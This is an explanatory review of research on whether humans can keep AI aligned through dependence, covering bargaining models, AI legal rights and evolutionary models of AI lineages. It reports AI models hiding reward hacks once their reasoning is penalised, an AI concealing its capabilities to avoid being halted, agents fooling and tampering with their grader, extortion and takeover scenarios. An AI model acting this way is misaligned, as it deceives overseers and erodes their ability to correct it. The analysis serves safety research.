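Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), reports that the model openly discussed shortcuts less often as the run went on, with hacking-related terms becoming 61% less frequent. But features of its solutions associated with hacking became 26% more common, and the share of hacks it did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If those features are a fair guide to the number of hacks, the number of unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled (1.26 × 36.4 / 11.2 ≈ 4.1).

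Google compared this with a similar run in which the grader could not see the model's reasoning. In that run, the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the model to mention them less. The run with the penalty was small and not part of any production model, and at its end the model still mentioned nearly two thirds of its hacks. Google cites the episode as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

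*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports a related effect from a different penalty, which discourages a model from drifting too far from its original behaviour. Open models trained with this penalty learned to hack while their written reasoning misleadingly described a real attempt at the problem, whereas those trained without it misbehaved more in other ways. A penalty can therefore reduce some kinds of misbehaviour while making a model's written reasoning a less reliable guide to the rest of its conduct.

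If developers penalised an AI for writing that it would cut off a town's electricity, it might similarly keep the plan but stop writing it down. Developers can revise a proxy in time only if they notice that it has started to do harm. In the worked example, people's utility was still above its starting level when the AI had taken seven of their eight units of freedom, so the AI's reasoning might have been the earliest warning available.

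## A bargaining model of humans and AI that need each other

People might not have to get an AI's values right if they can withhold something it needs. Technicians who keep a data centre running can ask for a lot in return, however little the AI cares about them. Mohseni (2026) uses a bargaining model to work out how much this protects people and when that protection ends.

### Payoffs, baselines and fallbacks

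In the model, humans and an AI divide one unit of resources. Humans get a share x and the AI keeps 1 − x. The human payoff is

u_H(x) = 1 − e^(−s·x)

where s is how productive resources are in human hands. Before AI, people have all the resources and s is 1, so their payoff is 1 − e^(−1), or about 0.632. This is the *pre-AI baseline*, b_H. AI then raises s, for example through better medicine and farming, so people need less to live as well as before. The share that gets them back to the baseline, x_h, is 1/s. If s is 10, a tenth of the resources is enough.

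The AI has a goal of its own, and its output towards that goal, G, depends on whether people are still able to help:

- G = κ × (1 − x) if humans get at least the share x̄
- G = κ × θ × (1 − x) if they get less

Here κ is the AI's capability, its output per unit of resources. The threshold x̄ is the smallest share that keeps human workers, institutions and infrastructure going. The AI's independence, θ, is the fraction of its productivity it would keep without them. At θ = 0 it would produce nothing without them, and at θ = 1 it would produce as much as before.

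The AI's overall payoff mixes its goal with concern for people:

u_A = (1 − α) × G + α × u_H

The weight α runs from 0, for an AI that cares only about its goal, to 1, for an AI that cares only about people. The human payoff has α/(1 − α) times the weight of the goal, and this ratio corresponds to b in the equations for mutual care.

The *disagreement point* is what each party gets if bargaining fails. For humans it can be lower than the pre-AI baseline, because failure could mean a war, or an AI that outbids them for land and energy. Suppose their payoff before AI was 0.632 and failure would halve it to 0.316. They would then rationally accept a deal worth 0.4, even though it leaves them worse off than before the AI existed.

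Mohseni predicts which deal the parties reach with a rule that the mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950. Each party's gain is its payoff minus its disagreement payoff, and the parties choose the deal with the largest product of gains. Two people dividing 100 coins get 50 each if neither would have anything without a deal. If one of them would have 60 anyway, and y is that person's share, the product (y − 60) × (100 − y) is largest at y = 80, so the other gets 20. Mohseni also gives the AI a bargaining power, p, between 0 and 1, which represents advantages such as patience and speed. The parties then choose the deal that maximises (human gain)^(1−p) × (AI gain)^p.

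### How long dependence protects people

Suppose an AI doesn't care about people (α = 0), and κ = 10, θ = 0.3, s = 10 and x̄ = 0.05. Without people, the AI produces 10 × 0.3 = 3. If it gives them a share x that keeps them working, it produces 10 × (1 − x), which is more than 3 as long as x is below 0.7. People need a share of only 0.1 to be as well off as before, so any share between 0.1 and 0.7 benefits both sides. If θ rises to 0.95, the AI can produce 9.5 alone and will give up a share of at most 0.05, which is less than the 0.1 people need.

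In general, a deal that benefits both sides exists only if

θ < 1 − max(x̄, x_h)

The share must be large enough both to keep people working and to leave them better off than before, so it must meet the larger of the two thresholds. In the example, the larger threshold is 0.1, and dependence can protect people only while θ is below 0.9.

Capability does not appear in this condition because it multiplies what the AI gains from cooperation and what it could do alone by the same amount. If κ were 1,000, the AI would produce 300 alone and 1,000 × (1 − x) with people, so it would still give up at most 0.7. Mohseni therefore recommends tracking how much AI systems still need human labour, chips and power, as well as how capable they are.

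People also have leverage if they can damage the AI. Suppose they could destroy a fraction γ of what it could produce with all the resources. A fully independent AI would then leave them above their baseline only if γ were larger than x_h. At κ = 10, damage of 1.5 units would be 15% of potential output, which is enough if people need a tenth of the resources. At κ = 1,000, the same damage would be only 0.15%. Mohseni assumes that the damage people can do will not keep up with capability. That is plausible for a fixed stock of weapons, but less so for attacks on power stations or chip factories, which could deprive even a very capable AI of a large fraction of its output. In both cases people have leverage only because they threaten the AI, so it would be better off if they did not exist.

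The existence of a good deal does not mean that the parties will reach it. The next table applies Nash's rule to the example with θ = 0.3, assuming that people would lose half their pre-AI payoff if bargaining failed:

| AI's bargaining power (p) | Human share | Human payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.215 | 0.88 |
| 0.9 | 0.090 | 0.59 |
| 0.99 | 0.050 | 0.39 |

People fall below their baseline of 0.632 once p passes about 0.87, even though the AI would lose 70% of its productivity without them. In the bottom row, the AI gives people only enough to keep them working.

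Mohseni considers a case in which the AI's independence and bargaining power rise together and people need a third of the resources. A deal that benefits both sides remains possible until θ reaches about 0.67, but people fall below their baseline at about 0.34. He also solved the model at 16,384 combinations of parameters. Without any care, a deal that benefited both sides was possible at 62% of them, but the two sides reached one at only 37%. These percentages depend on the parameter ranges he chose and are not probabilities.

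### How much care an independent AI needs

Once θ is 1, every unit that people get is a unit less for the AI's goal, so only care can keep them above their baseline. Giving them a share x is better for the AI than keeping everything if

α × u_H(x) > (1 − α) × κ × x

The left side is the value the AI puts on the human payoff, and the right side is the value of the output it gives up. Setting x to x_h and rearranging gives a lower bound on care:

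α > κ·x_h / (κ·x_h + b_H)

A larger share would not get round this bound, because each further unit adds less to the human payoff than the one before. The bound holds however the two sides bargain. If the AI has all the bargaining power, it simply picks the share it likes best, subject to people accepting it. It will go beyond x_h only if the next small gift is still worthwhile at that point. The human payoff there rises at a rate of s/e, or about 0.37 × s, so the requirement becomes

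α > κ / (κ + s/e)

| Capability (κ) | Human productivity (s) | Share people need | Lower bound on α | α needed at full bargaining power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0.1 | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.1 | 0.994 | 0.996 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.61 | 0.73 |

From the first row to the second, the lower bound rises from 0.61 to 0.994. In terms of α/(1 − α), the weight the AI must give the human payoff rises from 1.6 to 158 times the weight it gives its own goal. In the bottom row, human productivity has grown as much as the AI's capability, and the bound returns to its first-row value. When s equals κ, the two cancel, and the bound is 1/(1 + 1/e), or about 0.73, at any level of capability.

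The claim that AI will need nearly perfect alignment depends on the premise that, as capability grows, an extra unit of resources becomes worth ever more to the AI relative to its worth to people at their baseline. Mohseni calls this the *premise of insatiable goals*. He defends it on the grounds that people will always need some land, food and energy, whereas an AI with an open-ended goal can use anything it gets. His argument applies to an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible, but not to one that wants a fixed number, or only enough electricity to run.

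When Mohseni repeated his calculations for a goal whose value did not grow with capability, no combination of parameters required an α of 0.9 or more, compared with 42% of combinations for an insatiable goal. People still needed the AI to care about them, but less. Where the AI's independence and bargaining power were high and conflict would be very harmful to people, the median α required was 0.51 instead of 0.98. Giving an AI goals that can be satisfied might therefore help people as much as making it care more about them.

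People may also want to be able to correct the AI, whatever their standard of living. If control has half the weight in their payoff, the AI's goal is worth at most 1 to it, and control lets people correct the AI with probability 0.1, then an AI with full bargaining power leaves them in control only if α is at least 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.5), or about 0.17. If they can correct it with probability 0.5, α must be at least 0.5. More effective oversight reduces the AI's expected payoff from its own goal more, so the AI has to care more about people to accept it. A survival term creates the same conflict in the off-switch game.

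### Promises, hidden capability and faulty care

People who expect to lose their leverage might halt AI development while they can. Both sides could lose if a more capable AI would have had enough resources to make everyone better off. The AI could promise people a good share later, but it would have no reason to keep the promise once it was stronger.

In one of Mohseni's examples, people halt an AI that doesn't care about them in 65% of the possible future situations, which leaves both sides worse off. This rises to 86% when the AI's level of care, α, is 0.8, because a caring AI treats people so well at first that they have more to lose by continuing. More care prevents these halts only once α passes about 0.995. A binding commitment would also prevent them, and people are most likely to get one while they can still threaten to halt the AI.

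People would also need to know when to halt an AI. If they stop every AI that they know to be highly capable, a highly capable AI does better by appearing weak, whether or not it cares about people. Suppose being allowed to continue is worth 10 to the AI, and tests catch 30% of attempts to hide abilities. Hiding then has an expected benefit of 7, so the AI does better by hiding whenever the drawbacks of hiding amount to less than that. A capable AI caught hiding its abilities is therefore not necessarily hostile, and a low test score is weak evidence that an AI is safe to continue. Mohseni recommends not basing the decision to halt on capability alone.

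Care also protects people less if it attaches to a proxy. Suppose half of an AI's concern tracks the real human payoff and the other half attaches to something that no deal can change. This halves the weight it gives people relative to its goal. For an AI with α = 0.9, the weight falls from 9 to 4.5, so it bargains like an AI with α = 0.82. This error is mild because it only wastes some of the care. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, by contrast, a faulty proxy gives the robot a reason to use up whatever people forgot to include in it. Even sufficient care may not last, because AIs that care less can keep more resources and so spread, unless people reliably penalise them.

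### Whose work the AI needs

An AI can need human work without needing any particular person. Suppose two towns can each supply the technicians for a data centre, and the AI needs only one town's technicians. The towns will undercut each other until the winner gets no more than it would have had without a deal, even if the AI would stop running without technicians. Mohseni proves this for any number of identical suppliers. So people have leverage only if somebody controls the supply, as a union of technicians or the only country that can make a certain chip might.

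That leverage may not help everyone else. In one calculation, 5% of people control the chips and supply chains that the AI depends on. They stay above their baseline without any care from the AI until θ exceeds 0.92. Everyone else needs an α of 0.81 to stay above theirs when θ is only 0.5. The gap arises because Mohseni assumes the majority has less bargaining power and more to lose from conflict, which seems realistic for people who are easy to replace.

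Competition between AIs has the opposite effect. If several AIs want human partners, they bid up the human share, but never above 1 − θ, the full value of human cooperation to them.

### Comparative advantage

The best-known argument that people will stay useful relies on *comparative advantage*, which a worker has in a task if they give up less value elsewhere by doing it than others would. *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (Smith, 2024) gives the example of a fixed amount of computing power that can produce $1,000 of value in an hour as a doctor or $2,000 as an electrical engineer. A human doctor produces $200 in the same hour. The best arrangement is for the AI to do the engineering and the human to see the patient, for a total of $2,200, even though the AI is five times better at medicine. Making AI cheaper doesn't change this as long as computing power remains limited and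 has better uses.

Mohseni replies that comparative advantage shows only that θ is below 1. People must also add more than it takes to keep them at their baseline. In Smith's example, the doctor adds $200 to a total of $2,200, or about 9%. If people need 10% of the resources, the AI would give up $220 to gain $200. *On comparative advantage and AGI* similarly points out that the principle guarantees neither enough jobs for everyone nor wages above subsistence.

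Smith expects wages to rise because AI would make society rich, and rich people might pay $2,000 for a doctor's appointment. But he assumes that people own the AIs and receive the profits. He lists AIs demanding ownership of their own means of production as a separate worry. In Mohseni's model, the AI bargains for itself and keeps what it gets. Smith and Mohseni could therefore both be right, because they make different assumptions about who owns the economy.

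Mohseni's reply is weaker when different resources limit people and AI. His model has only one resource, so anything people receive is something the AI could have used. But people do not need AI chips to live. If an AI has plenty of food, land and electricity and is short only of chips, it can offer people things it hardly needs, and even work that adds 1% to its output could be worth the trade. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, give the example of an AI whose goal is to discover as many prime numbers as possible. It might give people vaccine formulas in exchange for maintaining its servers, so that its chips could keep searching for primes. If energy were the limit instead, they expect the AI to seize the power supply and let people "starve in the dark".

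The dispute therefore depends largely on how easily an AI can turn energy and land into chips. Smith thinks this is very hard. Under Rock's law, a rule of thumb, the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years. Energy prices have changed little, so energy cannot be the main obstacle. Mohseni could answer that an insatiable AI with enough time would build the factories anyway, and would then want the land and energy as well. When Smith reposted his essay in 2026, he said it amounted to a case for legal limits on data centres, so that AI never takes too much of the land and energy that people need. If people need such limits, comparative advantage protects them only while they can still govern AI.

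### Legal rights and trade

Salib and Goldstein want to use trade to prevent a war between humans and AIs. They begin with a game in which each side decides whether to attack. If both hold back, each gets a payoff of 3,000. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000. Each side gets more by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack. A contract not to fight wouldn't help, because no court would survive to enforce it.

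However, courts can enforce small contracts, such as one to exchange computing time for a vaccine. Salib and Goldstein therefore propose giving AIs the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damages. If each trade is worth 3 to each side, after 1,667 trades each side has gained more than the 5,000 it could have won by a surprise attack. They think a right not to be shut down would work less well because it benefits AIs only at people's expense, so AIs would expect people to withdraw it eventually.

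Salib and Goldstein's calculation counts a distant trade as much as an immediate one. They say that discounting the future would generally just mean that more trades were needed. But if an AI discounts by 1% per trade, an endless series of trades is worth only 3 / 0.01 = 300 to it, and it attacks. Trade is worth more than 5,000 only if the discount is below 0.06% per trade. The discount could easily be that low if the two sides trade thousands of times a day, but not if an impatient AI trades rarely. Even with a patient AI, each side does better to attack if it expects the other to. Salib and Goldstein see legal rights partly as a way for people to show that they intend to cooperate.

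Peace alone would not guarantee that people stay as well off as they were before AI. In another of Salib and Goldstein's examples, a war would destroy 20% of all resources and each side would have an even chance of winning the rest. Each side would expect 40% from fighting, so each would prefer any peaceful share above that. If the AI had a 90% chance of winning, people would expect only 8% from fighting and would accept any larger share. In Mohseni's model with s = 10, a share of 8% gives people a payoff of 0.55, below their baseline of 0.632.

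Mohseni's main reply is that the gains from trade disappear as the AI stops needing people. Salib and Goldstein agree that trade would not restrain an AI that needed nothing from people and could defeat them at almost no cost. They expect a long period before that, and suggest ways to prolong it:

- The law could forbid AIs to improve their own capabilities without human oversight, or to get better at particular tasks where people still have the edge.
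- People could build a system that would cripple the production of advanced chips if an AI attacked.

In Mohseni's terms, the legal duties would keep θ down and the threat to chip production would keep γ up. Both would work only while someone could enforce them. Mohseni argues that once people have lost their leverage, the enforcer would have to be either another AI, in which case it would matter whether that AI cared about people, or a constraint inside the AI itself, which is a form of alignment. *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human–AI Coexistence* (Chakraborty, 2026) presents a more hopeful model, in which humans and AI can settle into a stable partnership. That stability depends on governance, which the equations include as a separate term.

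The rights could also speed up the loss of leverage, because an AI that owns property can save up to buy robots, chip factories or political influence. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge this danger, but answer that in their model a moderately powerful AI without rights would attack at once, so the worst that rights could do is delay the war and make it harder for humans to win. That answer depends on their assumption that war is otherwise nearly certain. If people could keep such an AI under control for another decade without giving it property, the rights would be a much worse bargain.

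### AIs with little reason to harm people

The researcher Matthew Barnett also favours legal rights for AIs, but he is less worried about a time when AIs no longer need people. In replies to comments on *Consider granting AIs freedom* (Barnett, 2024), he argues that as people lose influence, harming them becomes easier but also less useful. Hardly anyone today has a reason to attack hunter-gatherers, because they rarely stand in the way of anyone's plans. If they ran the world's major governments, people who disliked their policies might have a reason. Barnett expects that even in a fairly bad outcome people could have a comfortable retirement, because AIs would add so much to the economy.

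Mohseni partly agrees. If bargaining fails and the partnership ends, people keep their pre-AI baseline as long as the AI can get what it wants without touching what they have. But they lose if the AI wants the same land, energy and materials and can outbid them. The history of hunter-gatherers supports Mohseni here. They lost most of their land to farmers and states that wanted to use it, even though they often posed no threat.

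A commenter on Barnett's post raised the further problem that an AI able to release a pandemic could demand money for not doing so. Paying would leave both sides better off than a pandemic, but the AI could demand more five minutes later. The terms would get worse for people as they had less to offer and war became less risky for AIs. Barnett accepted that extortion might occur but still thought people would end up no worse off than if AIs had never existed. For Mohseni's AI with strong bargaining power, that is true only if people would lose little from failed bargaining, or if the AI still has to pay them well to keep them working.

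### Mitochondria and horses

Very unequal partners sometimes stay together for a long time. Mitochondria, which supply most of the energy in complex cells, descend from bacteria that once lived independently. Salib and Goldstein mention small fish that safely enter predators' mouths to eat debris from their teeth. Mohseni replies that such relationships last because the stronger partner either still needs the weaker one or controls its reproduction.

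Both reasons apply to mitochondria. Cells still need the energy they supply, and most of their genes have moved into the cell's nucleus, which gives the host control over them. A partner can disappear once it is no longer needed, as happened when the single-celled organism *Monocercomonoides* acquired a chemical pathway that made its mitochondria dispensable. But almost all other complex cells still have mitochondria or remnants of them after more than a billion years, so dependence can last a very long time when a substitute is hard to find. AI's dependence on humans may end much sooner, because companies are deliberately working on substitutes for human labour.

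Horses are a closer comparison, since engineers did build their replacement. In Smith's account, horses declined even though feed had become cheaper, because people found better uses for the urban land and time that keeping them required. Nobody had to be hostile to horses for their numbers to collapse, which is a point against Barnett. But horses never had any leverage, because unlike people they could not own land, pass laws or agree to stop work until conditions improved. Their decline shows what can happen to a party that has no leverage and is no longer needed, but not how soon people would be in that position.

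People still keep some horses, largely for entertainment. These horses may be well fed and even loved, but their owners decide how many there are and which ones breed. Mohseni describes this kind of domestication as the outcome that a partnership with AI is meant to avoid.

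## An evolutionary model of AI that relies on human repair

For now, people decide which AI systems to run in large numbers and which to retire, much as owners decide which horses breed. Lo and Zhao model what this does to AI over many rounds of copying. In their model, AI systems that leave more copies become more common, without anyone bargaining or any AI having to know that it depends on people. They ask whether natural selection ever favours AI that benefits people, whether such AI lasts, and whether there is then enough of it for people to survive.

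### How shared failures can reward helpfulness

The basic unit is an *instance*, a fixed amount of computing power that can run one copy of a standard model. Instances that inherit the same way of behaving, such as those of one model family, form a *lineage*. A generation is one cycle of training and deployment. It lasts three months to a year, so a human generation spans 25 to 120 AI generations.

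In each generation, an instance takes one of two actions. The *aligned* action is to provide a service to people, such as public health work, which uses up a fraction c of the instance's resources. The *self-directed* action is to put all of its resources into making more instances. A lineage's *aligned share*, f, is the inherited probability that an instance takes the aligned action. "Aligned" describes only what an instance does, not whether it cares about people.

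With probability p, a failure hits every instance in a generation at once. The cause could be a flaw in shared weights, a power shortage or a coordinated shutdown. Lo and Zhao mention the roughly 10,000 agents that OpenAI ran at the same time on the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026, which a single fault in their shared systems could have affected together. After a failure, a lineage continues only through instances that people restore or that it restores itself. The average number of successors an instance leaves is:

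| Action | Normal generation | Generation with a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned | m × (1 − c) | s × h_H + h_A |
| Self-directed | m | (1 − s) × h_H + h_A |

Here m is the number of new instances that one instance can normally pay for. People restore an aligned instance with probability s and a self-directed one with probability 1 − s, so s measures how accurately they target their help. Human repair capacity is h_H, and the AI's own is h_A.

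Lineages grow by multiplication, so one very bad generation can wipe out the gains of many good ones. Brennan and Lo (2012), in *An Evolutionary Model of Bounded Rationality and Intelligence*, developed the method that Lo and Zhao use to deal with this. It ranks lineages by the average logarithm of their growth:

growth rate = (1 − p) × log(successors in a normal generation) + p × log(successors after a failure)

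Suppose failures have a 5% chance per generation, helping people takes 10% of an instance's resources, and m is 2. People restore every aligned instance and no self-directed ones, and the AI can't repair itself. The last column of the table starts from one unit of each lineage and follows it through nineteen normal generations and one failure:

| Aligned share | Successors, normal | Successors, failure | Average successors | Size after 20 generations |
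|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 0 | 1.90 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 1.98 | 0.1 | 1.89 | 43,000 |
| 0.5 | 1.90 | 0.5 | 1.83 | 99,000 |
| 1 | 1.80 | 1 | 1.76 | 71,000 |

The wholly self-directed lineage has the most successors on average. If the failure comes last, this lineage has already grown to more than two and a half times the size of the half-aligned one, but the failure destroys it. The fully aligned lineage survives the failure intact, but its protection leaves it with too few successors the rest of the time. In Lo and Zhao's simulation of six lineages with these settings, the half-aligned one eventually became the most common.

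Dependence alone does not produce this result. If people restored every instance with equal probability, an aligned instance would spend resources serving people and get nothing extra in return. For example, an AI lineage that kept a town's technicians healthy would help its rivals as much as itself if the same technicians also repaired the rivals' servers.

People could also reward aligned instances with data, chips or money in normal times, which can work even if failures are rare. If the reward is worth a fraction B of an instance's normal yield, selection favours full alignment once (2s − 1) × B is at least c. With 90% accuracy (s = 0.9) and a 10% loss of yield from alignment (c = 0.1), a reward of 12.5% is enough.

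### The two thresholds

When people offer only repairs, the aligned share that selection favours is

f = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s)/(2s − 1) − (1 − p)(h_A/h_H)/(2s − 1)

with 0 and 1 as its limits. The first term is the value of alignment as insurance. The second subtracts for repairs that people give to self-directed instances by mistake, and the third for repairs the AI can do itself. In the example, the first term is 0.5. If accuracy falls to 90%, f falls to 0.38, and if the AI can also repair itself a fifth as well as people can, f falls to 0.14.

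Selection favours some alignment only if people target their help accurately enough:

s > [(1 − p) × c × (1 + h_A/h_H) + p] / [(1 − p) × c + 2p]

Solving the same condition for the AI's self-repair gives a maximum:

h_A/h_H < (2s − 1) × p / [(1 − p) × c] − (1 − s)

| Chance of failure (p) | Cost of helping (c) | Minimum accuracy, no self-repair | Maximum self-repair, perfect accuracy | Highest possible aligned share |
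|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.74 | 0.53 | 0.5 |
| 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.86 | 0.20 | 0.2 |
| 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.78 | 0.41 | 0.4 |

In the middle row, alignment disappears once the AI can do a fifth of what people can do to restore it, however well people target their help. Comparing the first two rows shows that if engineers made shared failures rarer, human help would become less valuable to the AI and the tie would weaken.

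### Three ways the tie can weaken

An AI lineage might spend resources on its own repair capacity instead of on people. Suppose people target repairs with 95% accuracy (s = 0.95), h_H is 1, and p and c are as in the first row. Each unit of resources spent on helping people then yields (2s − 1) × h_H / c = 9 units of restoration after a failure. If a unit spent on repair robots yields 8, selection favours an aligned share of about 0.45 and no spending on robots. If better robots raise that yield to 10, the favoured aligned share falls straight to zero. The lineage still spends about 4.5% of its resources on insurance against failure, but all of it now goes to robots instead of to helping people.

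The tie can also weaken without any improvement in the AI's technology. If people can carry out only a fixed number of repairs, a growing AI population leaves fewer for each instance. In one of Lo and Zhao's simulations, an instance that fails and gets no human help leaves half a successor on average. Selection stops favouring alignment once the population has grown almost a hundredfold. The change is permanent if the AI population can keep growing without people. Otherwise, failures repeatedly shrink the population, and alignment returns each time.

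How much this matters depends on whether the help has to be divided, like spare parts for data centres, or can be shared, like a software patch that fixes any number of instances at once. Lo and Zhao assume divided help in this simulation and shared help when they study how the two populations affect each other.

People may also stop checking whom they help. Checking takes effort, and if aligned AI benefits everyone, people who never check benefit just as much. Targeting is then a *public good*, like street lighting. In the model, people inherit a tendency either to check or to help at random. If the benefits are completely shared, the checkers have fewer descendants and eventually disappear, and so does alignment.

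Checking can survive if checkers keep some of the benefit, but only once enough people check. With the first row's values and checkers who are 95% accurate, selection favours no alignment at all until about 54% of people check. Just above that level, there is still so little aligned activity that a checker's private benefit may not outweigh the effort. The share of checkers needed to make checking worth the effort is therefore higher.

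The inheritance part is hard to take literally, because companies and governments do most of the checking, and taxes can pay for a public good. But institutions can face the same incentive. A cloud company that screened its AI customers carefully would bear the expense alone and might lose business to one that did not. *Trust or Check?* (2026) studies a repeated game between people who use AI systems and the companies that make them, and also finds that the cost of monitoring is crucial. It recommends that policymakers keep that cost low, since companies could otherwise shift more and more risk onto users. Lower checking costs would also reduce the number of checkers needed in Lo and Zhao's model.

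### Whether the alignment is enough

Selection favours the aligned share that is best for the AI lineage's growth, which may be less than people need. Lo and Zhao describe human population growth as

human growth = growth without AI + AI's influence × [f × benefit − (1 − f) × harm]

AI's influence increases as AI becomes more abundant relative to people. If that influence has no limit, people need the aligned share of AI activity to be at least harm / (benefit + harm). When aligned activity does twice as much good as self-directed activity does harm, the required share is one third.

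With the first row's values and perfect accuracy, some alignment survives until the AI's self-repair reaches 53% of human capacity. But the aligned share stays above one third only while self-repair is below about 18%. At 30% self-repair, the share is about 0.22. If the AI could grow faster alone than people can, instances would still perform services for people while the human population declined towards zero. Even above the required share, the model guarantees only that the human population grows, and a large population could still fare badly, as with Butler's livestock.

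If the AI cannot repair itself at all, however, Lo and Zhao prove that it can't drive the human population to zero, as long as its influence has a limit and people's ability to make repairs falls to zero as their population does. With fewer people to make repairs, each failure destroys more of the AI. Its harmful influence then shrinks and people can recover. In a simulation with 80% accuracy, the aligned share was 0.20, below the required 0.32. The human population declined, the AI population collapsed, the human population recovered, and the AI began to grow again.

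This protection is weaker than it sounds, because the proof rules out a decline to zero but not a fall to a very small number. In the model, a population can recover from any size, but a real society might lose the skills to run a chip factory, or even to feed itself, long before the last person died.

When the AI can repair itself and grow without people, the two populations can reinforce each other's growth or speed up human decline. More people can make more repairs, which raises the aligned share and helps the human population grow further. If the human population shrinks, it makes fewer repairs, so the aligned share falls and the population shrinks faster.

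Chance can decide whether the aligned share passes the required 0.32 or falls to zero. Lo and Zhao ran two simulations from the same starting point, with 98% accuracy and an aligned share below 0.32. In one, five failures in the first human generation slowed the AI's growth. The aligned share had passed 0.32 by the fourth generation, and the human population kept growing after that. In the other, there was one failure and AI became abundant sooner. The human population began to decline before the aligned share reached 0.32, and the share then fell to zero. In 52% of 1,000 random sequences of failures, the aligned share passed the required level within ten human generations.

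### Penalising AI that does not help

People could refuse to deploy or fund AI systems that they judge to be self-directed. Mohseni makes reliable sanctions of this kind a condition for any lasting mutualism. But Lo and Zhao find that a penalty can be too harsh when people make mistakes. Self-direction is still an advantage if the penalty is too weak, but if it is too strong, genuinely aligned systems are wrongly penalized so heavily that systems which only appear aligned, or copy themselves outside human control, do better. In their example, real compliance wins only if the penalty removes between about 12% and 56% of a system's copies.

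Signs of both kinds of evasion have already appeared. Lo and Zhao point to a 2026 test at OpenAI in which roughly 1,200 agents devoted much of their activity to understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them. About 700 of them took part in an intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

Even genuine alignment may not last once the penalties end. Suppose people stop controlling which systems multiply and help all of them equally. If alignment uses 5% of an instance's resources, the size of a fully aligned lineage relative to a self-directed one falls to about 8% of its starting value within fifty AI generations.

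If people keep targeting their repairs, the aligned share can change slowly enough to mislead them. In one set of simulations, it still averaged at least 0.87 over the first human generation after control ended, even though in one of the three cases it was heading for 0.20, below the one third that people needed.

People could also lose the ability to impose penalties. Lo and Zhao apply their model to human skills that don't rely on AI. These skills protect people when AI fails but are less productive the rest of the time. The rarer such failures are, the fewer people keep these skills, until too few remain to control AI. A government could pay people to maintain them, as countries pay for armies in peacetime.

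### How much depends on the assumptions

The half-aligned lineage wins in the earlier example because half of its instances help people while the other half multiply. This assumes that instances choose independently, but copies of one model may well behave alike. If all instances in a lineage act together, selection favours either full alignment or none. With p = 0.05 and c = 0.10, full alignment then requires 88% accuracy when the AI cannot repair itself. With perfect accuracy, full alignment survives only while self-repair is below 16% of human capacity. If instances choose independently, some alignment survives while self-repair is below 53%.

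Failures in the model are also severe, since an instance that nobody restores leaves no successors. Copies of an AI's weights stored in several countries could let a lineage restart after a software fault with little human help. An AI would find it much harder to replace destroyed chips or power stations, so the model fits AI's dependence on hardware better than its dependence on software repairs.

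To see how restrictive their conditions are, Lo and Zhao drew 400,000 random combinations of parameters, assuming no self-repair and no rewards in normal times:

| Assumptions | Draws with enough alignment for people |
|---|---|
| Baseline ranges | 2.4% |
| Highly accurate targeting | 10.4% |
| Low cost of helping people | 20.1% |
| Normal-time reward of 20% | 36.4% |
| Frequent failures, accurate targeting, low cost and a low required share | 99.7% |

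These percentages are not probabilities, because nobody has a record of failures like those in the model to estimate p from, and the range for the required share is a guess. Comparing the rows is more informative. A substantial reward in good times helps more than improving accuracy or lowering cost alone, which suggests that people should not rely only on being needed in an emergency. The baseline is also generous in one respect, since 95% of the draws would produce no alignment if the AI had just a tenth of human repair capacity.

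Many results assume that AI reaches its favoured aligned share immediately. In the simulations of what happens after control ends, AI took a median of 600 to 2,200 generations to get close to that share, depending on the case. At fifty AI generations per human generation, that is 12 to 45 human generations. AI could change much faster if it improved itself deliberately. Lo and Zhao's companion paper, *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026), finds that agents which create variants of themselves, test them and keep the best adapt faster than natural selection does, if learning is effective enough.

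Deliberate redesign could also break the inheritance that the model relies on. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) points out that an advanced AI might design descendants that have little in common with it after a single generation. A lineage's record of helping people would then be poor evidence that its next version would help them, and people who relied on that record could restore a system that no longer did.

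It is also debatable whether natural selection describes AI at all. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, in *Evolvable AI*, distinguish "breeder" scenarios, where people control which systems reproduce, from "ecosystem" scenarios, where they do not. The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich are less worried about AI evolution, but they agree in *The Selfish Machine* that superintelligent AIs could be a grave danger if they started "going feral" and reproduced without human supervision. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry answers "nothing much". This responds to people who fear a plot by AI, but not to Lo and Zhao, whose model does not require AI systems to want anything. Their model of repairs mostly describes what would happen after people lost direct control over copying, so it is less relevant while companies still choose what to deploy.

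### Other models of two populations

Chakraborty also models humans and AI as populations that benefit each other, but without competing lineages. The model scores the state of society with one function, which rises with safety, mutual benefit, reversibility and room for AI to develop, and falls with conflict. In the main equations, every variable moves in whichever direction raises this score fastest, so humans and AI share an objective from the start. This rules out an AI that gains by lowering the score, which is the kind people most need to worry about.

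Chakraborty proves that society settles into the same stable state from any starting point if the forces that limit change are stronger than those by which humans and AI reinforce each other's growth. The equations treat governance as a limiting force, so they directly imply that more governance makes this condition easier to meet.

A simplified simulation gave less reassuring results. Of 1,225 starting points, 52.5% led to coexistence, 40.5% to domination by AI and 7% to a state with little benefit for either side, so the condition for a single stable outcome evidently did not hold. The most important factor was how developed AI was at the start, and highly developed AI usually led to domination. An index of coexistence fell from 0.991 to 0.320 without governance. It also fell to 0.352 with too much governance, because heavy restrictions held back AI's useful development. The percentages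 depend on the starting points chosen by Chakraborty, who presents the simulations as tests of the model, not as measurements of real societies.

Lo and Zhao's model is more useful for judging whether a tie between human and AI survival would last, because it includes competition between AI that keeps helping people and AI that stops. Chakraborty's model gives AI a level of development but no rival variants, so it cannot show whether a less helpful system would spread.

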